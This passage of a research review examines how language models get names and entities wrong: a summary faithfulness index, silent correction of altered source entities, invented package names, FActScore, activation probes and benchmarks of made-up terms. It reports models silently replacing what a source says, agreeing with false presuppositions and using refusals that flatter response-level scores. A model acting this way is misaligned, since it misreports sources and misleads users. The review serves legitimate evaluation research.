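Under the published formula, the index cannot exceed $2e/(2e+3)\approx 0.64$ or fall below about 0.20. Katwe and colleagues state that it equals 1 when the three penalties are zero, but since $e^0=1$, the penalties still add 3 to the denominator. The two papers report scores of 0.12 and 0.92 for individual summaries, so their calculations probably differ from the published formula.

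A more serious problem is that the formula barely favours faithful summaries. If the source, the reference and the generated summary contain exactly the same names, then EF, PH and OF are all 1, NH is 0 and LF is 0.5, which gives an index of 0.50. The index is also 0.50 if the generated summary and the reference share all their names but the source contains none of them. The over-focus factor penalises every name shared with the source, including those that belong in the summary.

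In training, the model wrote summaries of meeting transcripts, and an algorithm raised the probability of those that scored well. The index ranged from 0.0 to about 0.55 before training and mostly from 0.3 to 0.6 afterwards. The names also agreed more often with those in the reference summaries. Katwe and colleagues give only rough ranges. They report a strong inverse correlation between the index and this agreement after training. They interpret the correlation as a success, but taken literally it means that summaries with a higher index agreed less with the reference. The trained model also sometimes copied names exactly but reworded less.

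An outside evaluation was less favourable. The team entered four small summarisers in a 2025 competition, and *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge* (Shinde, Besacier and colleagues, 2025) reports GPT-4's grades for the results on a scale from 1 to 5. For covering the main topics of project meetings, the best of the four scored 1.08, compared with 3.67 for GPT-4's own summaries. The scores for European Parliament sessions were 2.96 and 4.78. The best system's project-meeting summaries averaged 36 words, compared with 429 for human minutes. The organisers did not test the same models without the reward, so the low scores may reflect the models' size. GPT-4's grades also agreed poorly with human ones and tended to favour its own style. The project meetings are a poor test of names because numbered placeholders replace the people and organisations in the transcripts.

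The best evidence on how well the index works comes from 16 summarisers that human experts had rated. Katwe and colleagues found that a system's average index had a correlation of 0.58 with its overall quality but only 0.15 with its consistency, the rating for agreement with the source. Most summaries had the top consistency rating, which makes a strong correlation with consistency harder to find. Even so, the index seems to reflect general resemblance to a good summary more than faithfulness to the source.

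### Models that correct the source

A model can write a true name and still be unfaithful to its source if the source is wrong. Zahraei and colleagues found that models sometimes reverse false claims when they summarise. In *Harmful Factuality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem with individual names. In their opening example, a student writes that Confucius was a US philosopher of the Civil War period, and a model asked to summarise the student's work describes him as Chinese.

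They replaced entities in 1,000 Wikipedia texts with false ones in two ways. The first method added random noise to the list of numbers that represents a name in BERT, an older language model, and chose the vocabulary word closest to the result. In the second, GPT-4o picked a different entity of the same type, such as Isaac Newton for Albert Einstein. Eight models then summarised the texts, rephrased them or answered questions about them.

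For summaries and rephrasings, Li and colleagues classified each altered entity by whether the output contained only the false name, only the original, both, or neither. They counted a harmful correction only when the original appeared without the false name. A summary that pointed out the mistake would usually contain both names, so it would not count.

The published rates are shares of all altered entities, and summaries leave most of these out. GPT-4o, for example, omitted 83% of the entities altered with noise. A second rate, calculated from the same results, covers only the entities that the summary mentioned in some form:

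| Model | Noise: original restored, of all altered | Noise: of those mentioned | GPT-4o's replacements: original restored, of all altered | GPT-4o's replacements: of those mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.9% | 6% | 1.5% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.8% | 20% | 1.9% | 6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8% | 19% | 1.5% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 32% | 2.1% | 10% |
| o4-mini | 7.7% | 41% | 3.5% | 14% |

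Larger models generally restored more names, which Li and colleagues attribute to the models' greater knowledge. The noise method may exaggerate the problem because it replaces even a long name with a single word. That word may fit the sentence badly, so the model may just be repairing an obvious slip. The replacements GPT-4o wrote look more like ordinary factual mistakes, and models restored far fewer of the original names in those cases.

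Position also has a smaller effect when only the entities mentioned in the summaries are counted. GPT-4o restored 11.8% of all the entities altered with noise in the first quarter of a text and 1.0% of those in the last quarter, partly because its summaries rarely mentioned anything from the last quarter. Among the entities they did mention, it restored 41% of those from the first quarter and 21% of those from the last.

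In some of these restorations, the model may have taken the right name from an unaltered mention later in the text rather than corrected the altered one. When Li and colleagues excluded entities that occur more than once in a text, GPT-4o's rate for its own replacements in the first quarter fell from 4.4% to 1.7%, though part of that drop is due to more omissions.

Telling the models to use only the given text and not their own knowledge roughly halved the rate for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o with the noise method. Whether a silent correction does harm depends on the task. It helps a reader who wants to learn about Confucius, but not a teacher who wants to know what the student wrote.

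### Package names in public registries

Programmers install packages of existing code by name from registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models that write code sometimes recommend packages that do not exist, which is a security risk because someone may later publish a malicious package under the invented name. Researchers can check the registry to find out whether a package exists, which is much harder to establish for a medal or a person.

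In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 code samples. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models, whose parameters anyone can download. According to *PackMonitor* (2026), the study found 205,474 distinct invented names.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) repeated the study with the same prompts and five newer models, collecting 199,840 responses in April 2026. In the latest version of his results, from November 2026, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist. The rate for the one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was 4.8%, but it is a large model, so this does not show that small open models have improved as much.

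The rates also depend on the prompts and the programming language. Across the five models, invented packages made up 2.3–3.1% of mentions for real questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, but 4.8–5.4% for questions written by a language model. Every model had higher rates in Python than in JavaScript, the opposite of the 2024 result. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so newer models may have been trained on them, which would make the measured rates too low.

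### Checking a name twice

Earlier versions of Churilov's study, which reported rates of 4.6–6.1%, used package lists from 2025 that lacked packages registered between then and the test. For the latest version, he looked up each remaining candidate in the live registries, using two independent methods per registry. He repeated the lookups at least 12 hours later and counted a name as absent only if both methods failed to find it in both rounds. If the methods disagreed, he marked the name as unknown and did not count it as an error. This keeps a temporary fault in one service from making a real package look invented.

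The date of the check also matters, because a name that does not exist yet may be registered later. Of 2,282 distinct names that did not exist when the models wrote them, 25 had become real packages about six months later. Churilov therefore compared each package's creation date with the time of the response, and still counted a name as an error if its package was created afterwards.

The corrections cut every model's rate by about a fifth, but the live check was not the main reason. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098:

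| Reason for removal | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Correct import name of a real package | 189 |
| Package already existed | 51 |
| Name that no registry would accept | 44 |
| Status unknown | 11 |
| Spelling variant of an existing package | 1 |

A program loads an installed package by its import name, which can differ from the package's name in the registry. For example, a programmer installs "opencv-python" but writes `import cv2`. The earlier versions counted such correct lines as invented packages. The latest version accepts an import name if a public list links it to a real package, unless the model also told the user to install something under that name. The list has about 1,157 entries, so some rarer import names probably still count as errors.

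The 2024 rates do not include this correction. If they contain the same mistake, part of the apparent improvement on the commercial average of 5.2% comes from better checking. Under the old method, some 2026 models have rates above that average and others below it.

The corrections also reduced the number of names invented by all five models, from the reported 127 to 104. Of these, 54 differ from a registered package's name by a single character, so they resemble corrupted names such as "Lippard" more than names made up from nothing. Churilov suggests that the models share some of these errors because they learned from the same tutorials and posts, which often refer to packages by informal names.

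### Worst per mention, best per response

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of the five models if the unit is a package mention and the lowest if it is a whole response:

| Model | Invented, of all package mentions | Responses with an invented package | Refusals | Responses with an invented package, refusals excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% | 3.4% |
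| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% | 3.1% |

Churilov counts any response without usable code as a refusal. A refusal names no packages, so it doesn't change the mention-level rate, but it counts as error-free at the response level. GPT-5.4-mini refused almost a third of the prompts, probably in part because Churilov ran it at its lowest reasoning setting to save money. The last column, calculated from the other figures, removes the advantage the model gained from refusals and puts it in the middle. Its response-level lead over Claude Haiku 4.5 was also small enough to be due to chance.

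A developer who wants to know how far to trust a recommended package needs the mention-level rate. Someone monitoring all of a model's output may prefer the response-level rate, which should appear alongside the refusal rate.

### Existing packages can still be wrong

Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, show how much a package count can depend on the checking software. They had Llama 3.1 8B write Python code and gave it a second attempt if their checker flagged a package. With the first version of the checker, 79% of runs still contained a flagged name after both attempts. That version counted "np", a common shorthand for the NumPy library, as a package, along with words such as "github" from ordinary sentences. Better extraction lowered the share to 57%, and a short table of import names and a software update together lowered it to 30%. The share was 28.7% on a larger set of 300 prompts,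 but Raj and Sahu wrote about a third of those prompts to provoke errors, some by naming fictional packages.

Half of the 179 names that Raj and Sahu flagged were in the registry. A classifier flagged these because of signs such as having few maintainers, and Raj and Sahu treat them as hallucinations that a check for existence would miss. Some may be false alarms. The most common was "pil", with 36 flags. PIL is the correct name for the image library Pillow in an import line, but not in an install command. The checker skipped its table of import names because an unrelated "pil" exists in the registry.

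An existing package can also be wrong for the task. Similarly, all of GPT-5.2's medical codes in Born and colleagues' test existed, but few matched the reference labels. *PackMonitor* builds the registry check into the writing process to try to eliminate invented packages. Even if this succeeds completely, someone still has to check whether the package does what the user needs.

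## Finding wrong entities in long free-form answers

A biography or a legal explanation usually has no source document to compare it with, and no registry lists every valid birthplace or court ruling. Someone has to look up each detail, which is slow, so researchers have also searched for signals in the model that predict which names are wrong. To test such a signal, they still need answers whose names someone has already checked.

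### Scoring a biography fact by fact

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, worked out a scoring method that many later studies build on. They chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages, asked each model to "Tell me a bio of" each person, and set aside any abstentions. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, split the biographies into atomic facts, and human annotators revised the result. Other annotators compared each fact with the English Wikipedia and marked it as supported, not supported or irrelevant. If $A_y$ is the list of atomic facts in a biography $y$, and $C$ is the reference, the biography's score is

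$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbb{1}[\,C\text{ supports }a\,],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if true and 0 if false. A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it answered.

The researchers chose facts over sentences because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported facts.

| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI (searches the web) |
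|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with an abstention | 0.5% | 14.2% | 9.3% |
| Facts per biography | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| FActScore | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Score without irrelevant facts | 49% | 65% | 85% |

The last row, calculated from the published label counts, shows how much it matters that irrelevant facts count against a model. PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the person.

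The method assumes that the reference is enough to judge every fact, that it never contradicts itself, and that all facts matter equally. To test these assumptions, Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts and found that not all of them were false. In 13 cases, a sentence in Wikipedia directly contradicted the fact. In another seven, the annotators inferred an error because the relevant page did not mention something it should have, such as a film role. Five were matters of opinion, three were annotation mistakes, one was irrelevant, and in one case Wikipedia itself was wrong.

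The score also does not count omissions, so a model can raise it by writing only the few facts it is most likely to get right, or by declining to write about obscure people.

ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the people who appear most often in training text to 16% for the rarest. PerplexityAI searches the web, but its score also fell by half. All three systems did worse on facts later in the biography. Min and colleagues suggest two explanations: biographies begin with common facts such as nationality and profession, and early errors may cause later ones. The experiments by Zhao and colleagues with GPT-4o favour the first.

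Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automatic version that retrieves Wikipedia passages and has a language model judge each fact. It estimated overall scores with an error of less than 2%. Its accuracy on individual facts could have been lower than 98%, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

### From facts back to phrases

A FActScore does not show which words are wrong, because splitting a text into facts rewords it. *HalluEntity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025, published version) mapped the verdicts on those facts back onto the original phrases, using the 157 ChatGPT biographies that remained after removing abstentions.

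One biography contains the sentence "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia." FActScore splits it into two facts, a true one about the date and a false one about the place. The two facts have the same structure, so the labels go to the phrases that differ, with "March 9, 1941" marked correct and "Ramos Mejia" marked wrong. Shared words such as "was born" and neutral words such as "in" count as correct. If a fact has no parallel, its label goes to the most informative phrase.

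GPT-4o applied these rules, and the researchers checked its labels. When GPT-4o accepted a phrase that FActScore had marked as unsupported, they searched Google, because Wikipedia leaves out many true details, and corrected the label if necessary.

The dataset has 18,785 units, of which 15% are wrong. The preprint and the published version give the same figures. The researchers also calculated error rates by word:

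| Words | Share in wrong phrases |
|---|---|
| Numbers | 36.2% |
| Common nouns | 33.6% |
| Proper nouns | 30.9% |
| Adjectives | 28.9% |
| Prepositions and similar words | 11.7% |
| First six words of a sentence | 9% |
| Middle of a sentence | 25% |
| Last six words of a sentence | 36% |

Most of these rates are well above 15% because every word in a wrong phrase counts as wrong, including prepositions, so a wrong four-word phrase counts four times. People's names had a rate of only 13.4%, probably because the prompt supplied the name of the biography's subject. The pattern by position has a partly similar explanation, since many sentences open with words such as "He was" and put the new information at the end.

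### Labels from a model that searches the web

Biographies and Wikipedia cover only a small part of what people ask about. Obeso and colleagues therefore used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search as the checker. They also wrote LongFact++, a set of prompts about ten times as large as the existing LongFact set, which has 2,280. The new prompts cover specialised topics, famous people, research questions with a request for references, and landmark US court cases. The researchers also asked for as many specific names, numbers and dates as possible, so the answers contain more checkable details than ordinary chatbot replies.

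Claude marked the entities in each answer, searched for evidence, and labelled each one "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". Its instructions required an entity to be correct in context, so Kraków in the Curie answer would be an error even though the city exists. Claude occasionally labelled a phrase it had made up, so a program discarded any phrase that did not appear word for word in the answer.

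A human annotator checked 50 entities without seeing Claude's labels and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. With so few entities, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. The check also does not cover errors that Claude never marked.

For a second check, the researchers had a language model reword Wikipedia passages and insert errors at known places, such as a wrong date or a misattributed quotation. Across 100 passages, the labelling system found 729 of the 904 inserted errors, a recall of 80.6%. It wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities it marked in unaltered text. The false alarms may partly reflect Claude's instructions to be sceptical of obscure details and to choose "Insufficient Information" when in doubt.

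### Correcting a rate for label errors

A false-alarm rate of 15.8% has a large effect when real errors are rare. Let $e$ be the true error rate, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-alarm rate. The measured rate is then

$$m=r\,e+f\,(1-e).$$

If 5% of entities are really wrong, the system measures $0.806\times0.05+0.158\times0.95\approx0.19$, or 19%. Only about one flag in five is a real error.

| True error rate | Measured rate | Share of flags that are real errors |
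|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.8% | 0% |
| 5% | 19.0% | 21% |
| 10% | 22.3% | 36% |
| 20% | 28.8% | 56% |
| 40% | 41.7% | 77% |

Solving the equation for $e$ gives a correction:

$$e=\frac{m-f}{r-f}.$$

A measured rate of 19.0% corresponds to a true rate of $(0.190-0.158)/(0.806-0.158)\approx0.05$. In the test with inserted errors, every miss was an error that the system had not marked as an entity at all, so strictly these misses should also be excluded from the total. Excluding them changes the measured rate only from 19.0% to 19.2% when the true rate is 5%.

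The correction works for averages and cannot identify which flags are false. At low error rates, it is also sensitive to the false-alarm rate $f$. If $f$ were 12%, a measured rate of 19% would imply a true rate of about 10%, twice the first estimate. A measured rate below $f$ gives a negative estimate.

Obeso and colleagues note that facts from Wikipedia are probably easier to verify than the claims models make on their own, so the system may do worse on ordinary answers. To get a usable rate, researchers have to estimate $r$ and $f$ on a sample of the text they are studying. Comparisons between models are somewhat safer, because the ranking is right if $r$ and $f$ are the same for both, although a true gap of 10 percentage points would be measured as 6.5.

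### Why low probability is a poor warning sign

Looking things up is too slow and expensive to do for every answer. An alternative is to measure the model's uncertainty, which should be higher for the names it gets wrong. Yeh and colleagues tested five uncertainty scores on the biographies. A higher score means more uncertainty, and an entity's score is the average over its tokens.

*Likelihood* uses the probability of the token $t_i$ that appears in the text, and *entropy* uses the whole distribution over possible tokens $v$:

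$$u_i^{\text{likelihood}}=-\log p(t_i),\qquad u_i^{\text{entropy}}=-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v).$$

*Claim-conditioned probability* tries to ignore uncertainty about wording. It takes the ten most probable tokens at a position, and a second model sorts out those that keep the meaning ($E$) and those that contradict it ($D$). The score is

$$u_i^{\text{CCP}}=-\log\frac{\sum_{v\in E}p(v)}{\sum_{v\in E}p(v)+\sum_{v\in D}p(v)} .$$

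*SAR*, short for "shifting attention to relevance", multiplies the likelihood score by a measure of how much the sentence's meaning changes when the token is removed. *Focus* gives every token outside a set of keywords, mostly names and other content words, a score of zero. For a keyword,

$$u_i^{\text{Focus}}=h_i+0.9\,q_i,$$

where $h_i$ combines likelihood and entropy after an adjustment for how common each word is, and $q_i$ carries over uncertainty from the earlier tokens to which the model gives most attention.

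The table shows the results with Llama 3 8B. Precision and recall are for the threshold that best balanced the two:

| Score | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.57 | 18% | 74% |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 17% | 86% |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.57 | 15% | 100% |
| SAR | 0.67 | 26% | 51% |
| Focus | 0.78 | 38% | 66% |

Since 15% of the units are wrong, a detector that flagged every unit would have a precision of 15%. Claim-conditioned probability did no better than that at its best threshold, and likelihood and entropy did only slightly better.

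One cause of these false alarms is that a sentence can often continue correctly in several ways. Yeh and colleagues give the example of an actress "appearing in films such as" *A Bronx Tale*, *Just Cause* and *Belly*. Any of the three could come first, so the model gives each a modest probability. If that probability is one third, a correct title has a likelihood score of $-\ln(1/3)\approx1.10$. A wrong birth year that the model gives a probability of 0.9 scores only 0.11, so the detector flags the correct title and misses the wrong year.

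Likelihood also raises many false alarms early in a sentence and misses many errors late, because models are least certain in the first few words and become more confident as the sentence continues, while errors are most common near the end. Focus partly corrects this by carrying uncertainty forward from earlier words. In a footballer's biography, it flagged the wrong "Shakhtar Donetsk in 2005" through its link to the earlier wrong phrase "Ukrainian club", but it also flagged many correct names. Some of its lead probably comes from the keyword filter, which separates names from words such as "is" and "to" without showing which names are wrong.

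AUROC varied much less between models than between scoring methods. Across 17 open models, it ranged from 0.54 to 0.62 for likelihood and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Focus. Larger models were rarely much better. However, these models calculated probabilities for biographies written by GPT-3.5, whose own uncertainty may have been more informative.

Obeso and colleagues tested models on text the models had generated and scored only the marked entities. On LongFact answers, entropy and a measure equivalent to likelihood reached AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.76. These scores are higher than those on HalluEntity but still weak.

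They also tested semantic entropy. For this measure, the model writes ten continuations from the point just before an entity, and GPT-4.1 groups those that mean the same. If $p(c)$ is the share in group $c$, the score is

$$H=-\sum_c p(c)\log p(c).$$

The score is 0.50 if eight continuations give Warsaw and two give Kraków, and zero if all ten agree. With Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC was 0.81 on TriviaQA, a set of short quiz questions, but 0.71 on LongFact answers. Long answers often allow several good continuations, as in the film example, and grouping by meaning does not help because the films are different.

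Asking a model whether a sentence it wrote contains a hallucination also works better for short answers than for long ones. Obeso and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.81–0.89 for quiz answers and 0.58–0.68 for sentences from long answers. Fine-tuning models for this task helped only slightly.

### Training a probe on labelled entities

Activations contain more information than the probabilities that the model calculates from them. Obeso and colleagues used the web-search labels to train the linear probe described earlier, which takes activations from about 95% of the way through the layers. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already calculated these activations.

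The labels cover whole phrases, even where only one token is wrong, as in the earlier example "born in 2002". Suppose the probe gives its four tokens, "born", "in", "20" and "02", scores of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.90, as a good probe should. A standard loss would sum $-\ln p_i$ over the four tokens to get 8.4, almost all of it from the first three. Training would then raise the score for "born", and the probe would start flagging correct birth dates.

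The *span-maximum loss* charges only for the highest score in the phrase, here $-\ln 0.90\approx0.11$. For a correct phrase, it pushes down the highest score, so every token has to score low. The full loss combines the two:

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\omega)\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{BCE}(y_i,p_i)+\omega\sum_s\mathrm{BCE}\Big(y_s,\max_{i\in s}p_i\Big).$$

BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is $-\ln p$ if the label is "error" and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it is "correct". The label of token $i$ is $y_i$, and the label of phrase $s$ is $y_s$. The weight $w_i$ is 10 inside marked phrases and 1 elsewhere, because most tokens belong to no entity. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token, which is more stable, and later concentrates on the most informative one.

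A stronger version also trains *LoRA adapters*, small additions to the model's weights that make its activations easier to read. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

| Test | Semantic entropy, AUROC | Linear probe, AUROC | Probe with adapters, AUROC | Recall with adapters at a 10% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
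| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

The training data contained no HealthBench answers. The quiz test is easier than it looks because the researchers kept only questions that the model got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five.

The mathematics result is more surprising, since the probes were trained only on entities. The highest token score in each solution was used to predict whether the final answer was right. The probes may therefore have picked up a more general sign of correctness. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, though, semantic entropy matched the linear probe on these problems, both with an AUROC of 0.85.

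Adapters can change what the model writes. When nothing limited these changes, GPT-4.1 preferred the answers of the 8-billion-parameter model with adapters to the original model's only 36% of the time. A penalty for moving away from the original model's token probabilities removed this loss of quality and barely lowered the AUROC.

### What a probe learns from the labels

A probe trained on one model can also detect wrong entities in another model's text when the first model processes that text. The AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on text from the probe's own model, which suggests that much of the signal is also available from a model that did not write the text. Probes on larger models performed better, and all probes performed worse on text written by larger models, perhaps because the probed model had not learned some of the correct facts.

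Probes trained only on quiz questions scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers. On short answers, probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 below those trained on short ones, so the expensive labels for long text seem to be worth collecting.

These AUROCs measure agreement with Claude's labels, which include false alarms. Suppose a detector ranked every real error above every correct name but could not predict which correct names Claude would flag by mistake. If a share $s$ of Claude's flags were real errors, the detector's AUROC against the labels would be $s+(1-s)/2$. With the false-alarm rate from the Wikipedia test and a true error rate of 20%, this AUROC would be 0.78. It would reach 0.90 only if about 44% of the entities were wrong.

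Either Claude raises fewer false alarms on ordinary answers than in that test, or the probes have partly learned to predict those false alarms. The probes could easily learn this if both they and Claude tend to flag obscure names. Obeso and colleagues relabelled 224 answers with Claude Opus 4 and found AUROCs about 0.01 higher, but two Claude models may well make the same mistakes.

For a user, precision matters more than AUROC. In an answer with 100 entities, five of them wrong, the best LongFact probe would catch three or four of the errors at a 10% false-alarm rate, but would also flag nine or ten correct names. There could be more false alarms in practice, because the test scored only phrases that Claude had marked as entities, while a live detector runs on every token.

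Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping an answer whenever a token's score passed 0.5. On SimpleQA's short factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B then attempted 19% of the questions instead of 76%, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 28% to 50%. Wrong answers fell from about 55% of all questions to 9%, but correct answers also fell, from 21% to 10%. The researchers consider this loss of correct answers too large for practical use.

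Probes also learn the imprecise boundaries of the entity labels they are trained on. Half of the marked phrases had five tokens or fewer, but a tenth had 13 or more, partly because Claude sometimes marked a whole clause, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946".

### Newer detectors and their uses

In 2026, several groups extended this work to other models and kinds of text. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used the LongFact++ prompts with Gemma 3 12B and obtained labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. They trained one probe to find where each entity begins and ends and another to classify whether it is wrong. Separating the two tasks was critical for reliable results, and it lets the detector work without an annotator marking the entities first.

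They then used probes to train the model. When the detector flagged an entity, the model had to keep, retract or correct it. Further probes scored its retractions and corrections, and these scores served as the reward. The probes read the original model's activations, so the trained model could not earn a higher reward just by changing its own activations. Each score cost about one-ninetieth as much as a verdict from Gemini.

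The complete system, which chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction, reduced hallucinations by 58% compared with the original model. Of that reduction, 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer errors before correction, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The remaining 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer while the model was still writing it, which reduced errors in the text that followed.

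That last effect is relevant to the dispute about snowballing. Correcting a model's errors before it continues seems to prevent later ones, but this does not prove that the original errors would have caused the later ones, because the corrections may also act as examples that make the model more cautious.

A linear probe reads one token at a time, while the attention-based probes that Prasad and colleagues used learn to weigh the activations of many tokens. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) compares the two types before a model starts its answer and reports an AUROC up to 0.23 higher for attention probes. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trains probes on separate steps of long written-out reasoning. Compared with simple averaging, a representation designed for individual steps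 raised the AUROC by about 3% to 6% in three models.

Another option is a separate detector that needs only the text. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained small Qwen3 models to flag wrong passages in mathematical solutions by GPT-4o-mini. The training labels came from four other models. On one set of problems, training raised the smallest detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 10 to 64 out of 100. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model about fifty times larger, scored 55.

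The largest detector, with 8 billion parameters, reached only 65, so size made little difference there. The smallest detector flagged about a tenth of the tokens in error-free solutions to one set of competition problems. GPT-5 and o3 provided the reference labels, so the scores measure agreement with those two models. The study also covers mathematics, not names. Its introduction argues that search tools can largely remove factual errors, but PerplexityAI's results on rare people give reason to doubt this.

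Detectors that read text could be applied to leading commercial models, whose activations outsiders cannot see. Obeso and colleagues' results suggest this would be harder than checking small models, because their probes did worse when the model that wrote the text was larger than the model that read it. None of these studies tested a detector of wrong names on text from the strongest models of 2026.

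## Asking models about terms and entities that do not exist

Checking a long answer takes a reliable reference and a lot of work. Researchers can avoid both by asking a model about something they made up. Any description the model gives is then an error, because there is nothing to describe. Researchers still have to show that the name refers to nothing, which was the difficulty with the medal in the Curie answer, but they only have to do this once and can then use the name to test any model.

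### Building the names

PhantomBench, by Jung and Gonen, contains 62,411 invented names, of which 36,901 are terms and 25,510 are entities. To make the terms, a program first splits real words at common prefixes and suffixes and joins the start of one to the end of another, so "enteric" and "macromolecule" give "entermolecule". It then replaces half the words of a real medical, scientific or legal term with these blends or with words from other terms, so "nuclear chemistry" becomes "entermolecule chemistry".

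The entities are mostly events, whose names tend to follow patterns. The program collects phrases that recur in a category, such as "Battle for", and combines them with rarer words from the same category. This produces names such as "Battle for Wagner" and the less convincing "Methods in Intelligent Human".

Some of these combinations exist by chance. Jung and Gonen therefore searched for each one in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents with more than 2.6 trillion tokens, and discarded any that appeared even once. This eliminated 31,001 of the 109,573 candidates. They then removed some of the entities that shared a pattern.

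They asked models whether each thing exists, what it means, and what date and place belong to it. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each response abstained. If $r_i$ is the response to question $i$ out of $N$, the *hallucination rate* is

$$\mathrm{HR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\,r_i\text{ does not abstain}\,].$$

This is a response-level rate. On a sample of 120 responses, the judge agreed with four human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

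### Denying that a thing exists, then describing it

For a subset of 1,060 invented terms, these shares of responses treated the term as real:

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 9% | 4% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
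| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 40% | 22% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 14% | 27% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted 6% of the terms as real when asked whether they exist, but described 42% of them when asked what they mean. For entities, the figures were 9% and 31%. Jung and Gonen attribute the gap to the second question's *presupposition* that the term or entity exists.

The questions also differ in whether a model can work out a reasonable answer from the wording. One invented term is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug, so a model that explains the phrase as skin inflammation caused by levamisole has read it sensibly, even if no doctor uses the term. A model asked for a date cannot work it out from the wording in this way.

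A response can contain no date and still imply that the term exists. In a finer classification of the responses, Jung and Gonen count statements that a term has no particular date as abstentions. Llama 3.1 8B's 1% on dates therefore does not mean that it identified 99% of the terms as invented.

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, better isolated the effect of presupposition by keeping each claim fixed and varying how strongly the user assumed it was true. They used about 13,000 real claims about health, science and general knowledge, many of them false, rather than invented names. They presented each claim at five levels of presupposition, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence and citations.

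Models agreed more often with both true and false claims when the presupposition was stronger. Even with reasoning switched on, they failed to dispute 26–42% of the false claims on average, and 37–70% when the presupposition was strongest. In those strongest cases, the user also told the model to argue for the claim, so some of the agreement may have come from following instructions.

Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses that supported false claims and found that the written-out reasoning expressed uncertainty in 57% of them. A model can therefore express uncertainty in its reasoning and still give the answer that the question assumes.

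### Models that also abstain on real names

A model that always replied "I don't know" would get a perfect score on invented names. HalluLens, by Bang and colleagues, also includes answerable questions, which reveal this problem. The researchers made 8,000 names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines by mixing words from real names, and checked the results against databases of species and drugs. Two language models proposed another 1,950 names of businesses, events and products, and a third combined their proposals, because models often classified names they had generated themselves as fictional. Each of these combined names also had to have no match in a web search.

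Their *false acceptance rate* is the share of invented things that a model treats as real. Among 13 models from 2024, it ranged from 7% for Llama 3.1 405B to 86% for Mistral 7B. The next table sets abstention on invented names beside abstention on HalluLens's short questions from Wikipedia, and the last column subtracts one from the other:

| Model | Abstained on invented names | Abstained on answerable questions | Difference, in points |
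|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 93% | 57% | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 83% | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70% | 16% | 54 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 4% | 54 |
| Mistral 7B | 14% | 8% | 6 |

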